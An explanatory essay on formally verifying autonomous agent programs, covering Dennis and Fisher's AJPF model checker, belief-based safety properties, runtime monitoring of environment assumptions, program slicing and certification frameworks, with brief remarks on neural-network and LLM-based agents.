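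The handover is one of eleven case studies in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report on a 2024 workshop of about thirty researchers and practitioners, including Dennis and Fisher. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues say that extending the handover study's approach beyond narrowly defined tasks remains a problem. They also ask how many tests are enough for an autonomous system.

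They describe how to combine results from different techniques as an open question. Like Winikoff in 2010, they ask whether anyone can quantify the overall confidence. They also ask how developers can be sure that different techniques are checking the same property. Winikoff addressed a similar problem for one small program when he compared the code with the model by enumerating the starting states of both.

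## How does his argument bear on the model checking of Dennis and Fisher?

When Winikoff assessed AJPF in 2010, it had checked only toy programs. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and their colleagues have since applied it to programs that make decisions for satellites, unmanned aircraft and convoys of cars. Their view of what a proof about such a program should establish also differs from Winikoff's.

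### How AJPF works

The translations that Bordini, Fisher and colleagues had earlier written for existing model checkers covered only AgentSpeak. To support another BDI language, somebody would have had to encode its states by hand again, which Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Model checking agent programming languages*, call tedious and error-prone. They wrote a toolkit of Java classes for the things BDI languages have in common, such as beliefs, goals, plans and the cycle in which an agent chooses what to do. A check then works like this:

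1. A developer uses the toolkit to write an interpreter for a BDI language, which is a Java program that runs agents written in that language.
2. The agent runs in its interpreter on a modified version of the Java virtual machine, the software that executes Java programs. The modified version can explore every possible execution.
3. Wherever the Java code makes a random choice, such as whether a sensor detects a person, the search splits and follows both branches.
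4. The interpreter notifies the model checker when the agent reaches a state that matters, and the model checker compares the execution with a formula.
5. If an execution breaks the formula, AJPF reports it as a counterexample.

The formulas use temporal logic with extra operators for what the agent believes (B), has as a goal (G), intends (I) and does (A). These words have narrow meanings. An agent believes a statement if the statement is in its store of beliefs or follows from those beliefs by the language's rules, and it intends a goal once it has selected a plan for that goal.

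Dennis, in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, gives a very small example of an agent that has one plan to stop if it believes there is an obstacle and another to follow a path if it believes there is one. The property to check is that the agent tries to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle. There are only four cases, since each belief may be present or absent. If the programmer has given the path plan priority, the check fails when the agent believes there is both an obstacle and a path. Dennis says that such errors, where several things happen at once, are typical of those model checking finds.

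AJPF addresses one of Winikoff's worries because it lets a developer check the same agent program that will later run, rather than a separate model of it. Winikoff had written out his robot's program in AgentSpeak but ran a version in Lua, a general scripting language, and he needed a further comparison to show that his code and his abstract model agreed.

The model checker handles only Java, so the developer still has to write a Java stand-in for the sensors, motors and everything else outside the agent. AJPF also can't check whether the formula expresses what the users need, or predict what people will do around the machine.

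### Choices instead of outcomes

Winikoff wants a specification to describe the world, for example by requiring that no rubbish be left on the grid. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in an earlier article also called *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, set out to prove something about the agent's decisions, namely that it never chooses an option it believes will lead to a bad situation:

B(p → ◇bad) → ¬I p

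If the agent believes that achieving p will eventually lead to something bad, it does not intend p. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) also restate ordinary requirements in terms of the agent's beliefs. "Nothing bad ever happens", □¬bad, becomes □B¬bad, which requires the agent to believe at every moment that nothing bad is happening. Likewise, "something good eventually happens", ◇good, becomes ◇B good.

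To check such formulas, they work out from the program which percepts (items of information from outside) the agent can receive, and then let any combination of them arrive at any time, rather than modelling how the world responds to the agent. A cruise control described by Dennis can receive four percepts: it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. That gives 16 combinations each time the car acts, and 4,096 possible sequences over three actions. A property that holds in every possible sequence holds however the world behaves, as long as the list of percepts is complete.

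This removes many hidden assumptions, but it makes some desirable properties impossible to prove. In one example from Fisher, Dennis and Webster, one robot searches for earthquake survivors and another lifts rubble off them. Nobody can prove that the lifting robot will eventually believe a trapped person is free, because its sensors might never report it. Fisher, Dennis and Webster therefore verified a conditional statement. If the robot always eventually believes that the rubble is clear after intending to free somebody, then it will eventually believe that a person is free after receiving a message that the person is trapped. The assumption is written into the formula, where a reader can question it. Winikoff found that his own proof lacked such an explicit statement of its assumptions.

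Other methods have to cover the rest of the system. Fisher, Dennis and Webster propose mathematical analysis and simulation for the control system that carries out the agent's decisions, and tests in real conditions for the hardware. For a satellite that should keep to a set path, AJPF can show that the agent will intend to return once it believes it has drifted, but not that its sensors will detect the drift.

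Even this limited kind of check revealed mistakes. A broken fuel line can push the satellite off its path, and if a request to move somewhere else arrived during the recovery, the agent could try to go to two places at once. The researchers found this and other bugs when verification failed.

### Are their reasons good ones?

Fisher, Dennis and Webster give two reasons for verifying an agent's choices. The practical reason is that no model of the real world is exact, so nobody can say for certain what an action will do. The other is that we regard people as behaving safely if they take account of the information they have and competently make the safest decision they can. Aircraft certification usually just assumes that a properly informed pilot will try to keep the aircraft safe, whereas an agent program can be inspected to see whether it tries to. The three also think it matters whether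 a machine causes danger knowingly or by accident.

The practical reason rules out certainty about outcomes, but researchers can still gather evidence about them. Webster, Western and colleagues used an inexact model in their handover experiments, but it still supported a conclusion about how often the robot would succeed, because they expressed that conclusion as a probability and compared it with measurements.

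The comparison with people is incomplete, because we also blame people for failing to look. A driver who never checks the mirror can truthfully say that they saw no danger. Similarly, an agent with no obstacle sensor never believes that there is an obstacle, so it never knowingly drives into one. Developers can partly avoid this by requiring a positive belief before a risky action. "The car accelerates only if it believes that it is safe" is a stronger requirement than "the car does not accelerate if it believes that it is unsafe", because it also forbids accelerating when the car has no information.

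Suppose Winikoff's robot wrongly believes that a dirty square is clean, finishes the other squares and stops. It has failed Winikoff's corrected goal, which concerns the real rubbish, but it passes the standard of Fisher, Dennis and Webster because it stopped only when it believed that every square was clean.

The cleaning robot's original goal was already a requirement about belief, and Winikoff considered that a mistake. Fisher, Dennis and Webster choose such requirements deliberately, but they also call for a separate analysis of how accurate the agent's beliefs are. For the robot, that analysis would have to identify the old maps, missed grips and dropped litter that can make its beliefs wrong. Without the analysis, the owner would have a valid proof but wouldn't know whether the floor is clean.

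Dennis and Fisher's method would probably catch another of the robot's failures, its endless attempts to pick up rubbish from an empty square. If the environment used in the check allowed the gripper to come up empty at any time, AJPF would find an execution in which the robot never comes to believe that the grid is clean. Winikoff's informal proof had wrongly ruled out such an execution.

A guarantee about an agent's choices is therefore useful because it rules out some errors, and after an accident investigators would look for faults in the agent's information instead of its decisions. But the user of a cleaning robot wants a clean floor, and to show that good choices will produce one, a developer also needs evidence that the robot's beliefs are accurate and that its actions work.

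### Combining proofs and monitoring assumptions

Dennis describes how her group has tried to connect such evidence. In a platoon of cars, each vehicle automatically follows the one in front. The group used AJPF to prove that a car never starts to join unless it believes the leader has agreed. It then used UPPAAL, a model checker that handles timing, to prove that if a car receives the leader's agreement, the car that will follow it has already increased its distance from the one in front. Together, these results suggest that no car starts to join before there is room.

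That conclusion covers what happens on the road as well as what the agents believe, but it depends on the joining car being right that it received a confirmation. UPPAAL also checked simplified versions of the agents, so that half of the argument again relied on a separate model.

Another example is a search and rescue rover. The group wrote a contract for each component, stating what it assumes and guarantees, and then used logic to derive properties of the whole rover. The component that chooses where to go was supposed to pick the hottest location in any set of candidates, unless the battery needed charging. AJPF proved this only for particular locations built into the check. That resembles the small cases of Winikoff's shallow scope.

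Letting any percept arrive at any time also makes checking slow, so Dennis's group sometimes adds assumptions about the environment. For the cruise control, they assumed that the driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe. They then checked that once the car has believed that it is safe, it keeps returning to a state in which it believes that it is safe or that it is braking. The two assumptions cut the check from 4,906 states and just over 32 minutes to 1,677 states and under eight and a half minutes.

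Drivers can break these assumptions, so the group uses software to turn the same formal description of permitted events into both the environment for the check and a monitor that watches events while the car is running. To test this, they removed the part of the cruise control that overrode a driver who accelerated unsafely. The altered program still passed the check under the assumptions, but failed when any percept could arrive. In a motorway simulation where the driver could accelerate at any time, the monitor detected the broken assumption and issued a warning.

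This is close to Rushby's proposal to monitor a safety case's assumptions during use, which Winikoff had discussed in 2010. Monitoring makes a hidden assumption less dangerous once somebody has written it down. But the monitor can respond only to events it receives. The cleaning robot never senses a square again if it believes the square is clean, so a monitor relying on the robot's own sensors would have nothing to detect. Dennis also leaves open what the system should do after a warning, such as record the problem, hand control to a person or enter a safe mode.

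### Winikoff's work with Dennis and Fisher

Winikoff later helped to make AJPF faster. *Slicing Agent Programs for more Efficient Verification* (Winikoff, Dennis and Fisher, 2018) presents a new method of removing the parts of an agent program that are irrelevant to the property being checked. The older method, from Bordini and colleagues, kept or deleted whole plans, but the new one can shorten a plan that it has to keep. It follows the order in which steps run, including what happens after a plan fails, and keeps any step that can affect the property, directly or by changing a belief that matters later. It replaces each of the other steps with one that does nothing.

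They tried it on two programs:

| Program | Original | Older slicing | New slicing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, 9 plans | 12.4 seconds | 5.1 seconds | 5.3 seconds |
| Satellite control, 35 plans | about 38 minutes | no improvement | about 27 minutes |

On the cruise control, the new method was no faster than the old one, though it may be safer, because the old one kept only three plans and seemed to delete some that the program needed. On the satellite program, both methods left 24 plans, but the new one also trimmed the plans themselves, and the number of states fell from 117,554 to 67,670. Cutting the time by about 30 per cent is useful, but it doesn't change how large a program a developer can hope to check.

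Slicing also brings back a risk that AJPF had removed. The model checker now examines an altered program, so if the slicing is wrong, a successful check may not apply to the original. Winikoff and colleagues explained why each step should be safe but left a formal proof for later. They also prepared the programs and made the final cuts by hand, using software for the more complicated analysis in between. One of the cuts relies on the explicit assumption that the environment does not count the agent's actions, which holds for an environment in which any percept may arrive.

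According to the paper's introduction, traditional testing cannot feasibly assure agent programs, "leading us to formal verification". In 2010, Winikoff started from a similar doubt about testing but concluded that developers needed other evidence as well as formal verification. If testing is not enough, something must be added, but it doesn't follow that formal verification will be enough. The sentence also goes further than his 2017 result, which found a weaker standard of testing feasible. Still, one sentence of motivation in a jointly written paper about a tool is weak evidence that he had changed his mind.

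### What a regulator would need

Winikoff's next paper with Fisher, *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020), returns to the broader question of how a regulator could approve a system that makes its own decisions. It divides such a system into three layers. The reactions layer handles immediate control, as an autopilot does. The rules layer follows explicit rules, such as the rules of the air. The principles layer decides what to do when the rules don't fit, for example whether to cross into the opposite lane to get round an obstacle.

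They then compare five ways of checking such systems, and conclude that none is sufficient alone:

| Method | What it offers | A main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking | An automatic search of every execution, with a counterexample if one fails | The result is only as good as the model and the requirement |
| Theorem proving | A proof that a computer has checked | It demands the most expertise and gives no automatic counterexample |
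| Static analysis | A fast search for common bugs without running the program | It cannot know what the programmer intended |
| Run-time verification | A check on the system while it is in use | It may detect a violation too late to prevent harm |
| Testing | Evidence from the complete, running system | It cannot show that bad behaviour never happens |

Dennis and Fisher mention monitoring for broken assumptions as one way to compare a model with the real environment, but note that the example tried so far was simpler than any real autonomous system.

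Their most direct response to Winikoff's 2010 argument concerns where specifications come from. If a system will take over a job that requires a licence, Fisher and colleagues suggest starting with what the licence tests. Some tests would need to change. A written exam works for people partly because they can't memorise every answer, but software might be able to, so an examiner should check whether it can apply the knowledge in realistic situations.

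Developers also have to identify the requirements that a licence leaves unstated. Nobody needs to write down that a human pilot should notice if a wing comes off, but somebody has to write that down for software. Regulators must also state what the system has to achieve, because an air traffic control program could otherwise prevent every collision by grounding all the aircraft. Winikoff had found similar omissions in his robot's goal. The paper lists questions to ask but doesn't test whether they catch such omissions.

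The paper also matches effort to risk, as Winikoff had proposed. One of its cases is a robot vacuum cleaner. All five methods would suit the robot's control and rule-following, but Fisher and colleagues report that people often consider them not worth the trouble because little can go wrong. For a driverless train, Fisher and colleagues expect formal methods and extensive testing.

### Systems without an explicit agent program

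AJPF needs a program with beliefs, goals and plans that it can inspect. Fisher, Dennis and Webster acknowledged in 2013 that neural networks can also act autonomously, but noted that their reasons are often opaque. They proposed keeping the important decisions in an explicit agent and leaving other tasks to other components. For example, a neural network might recognise obstacles in camera images and pass the result to the agent as a belief. AJPF could check what the agent does with that belief, but not whether the network identified the obstacles correctly.

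Researchers have several ways to address that remaining part. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, the 2026 workshop report, describes tools for trying to prove that a trained network satisfies a specification, for example by calculating the range of outputs that a given range of inputs can produce. Another approach is to use a shield, which restricts a learning agent's actions during training and use so that they satisfy safety rules written in temporal logic. This doesn't require anyone to understand the agent's reasons.

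The report lists serious limits. Verification of neural networks is hard to scale up and covers a restricted range of properties, while a shield depends on a correct and useful simplified model of the environment. Developers may also struggle to write a specification at all for requirements such as "avoid collisions with pedestrians" or letting people pass when politeness calls for it. In one case study, an underwater vehicle uses neural networks to interpret sonar while it follows a pipe. The researchers verified aspects of the networks and of the whole control loop, and added simulation and runtime monitoring, but uncertainty about the environment remained an open problem.

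An agent built on a large language model is similarly hard for AJPF to check. It chooses its next action using learned numerical weights, so it has no plan library for a model checker to search, and the reasons it writes down may not match how it reached its decision. Developers could place an explicit agent program between the language model and the outside world, and allow the language model only to report information or propose actions from a fixed list. AJPF could then check how that program responds to every possible report and proposal. It still could not verify that a report was true, so the agent might stop work on a dirty floor because the language model had described it as clean.
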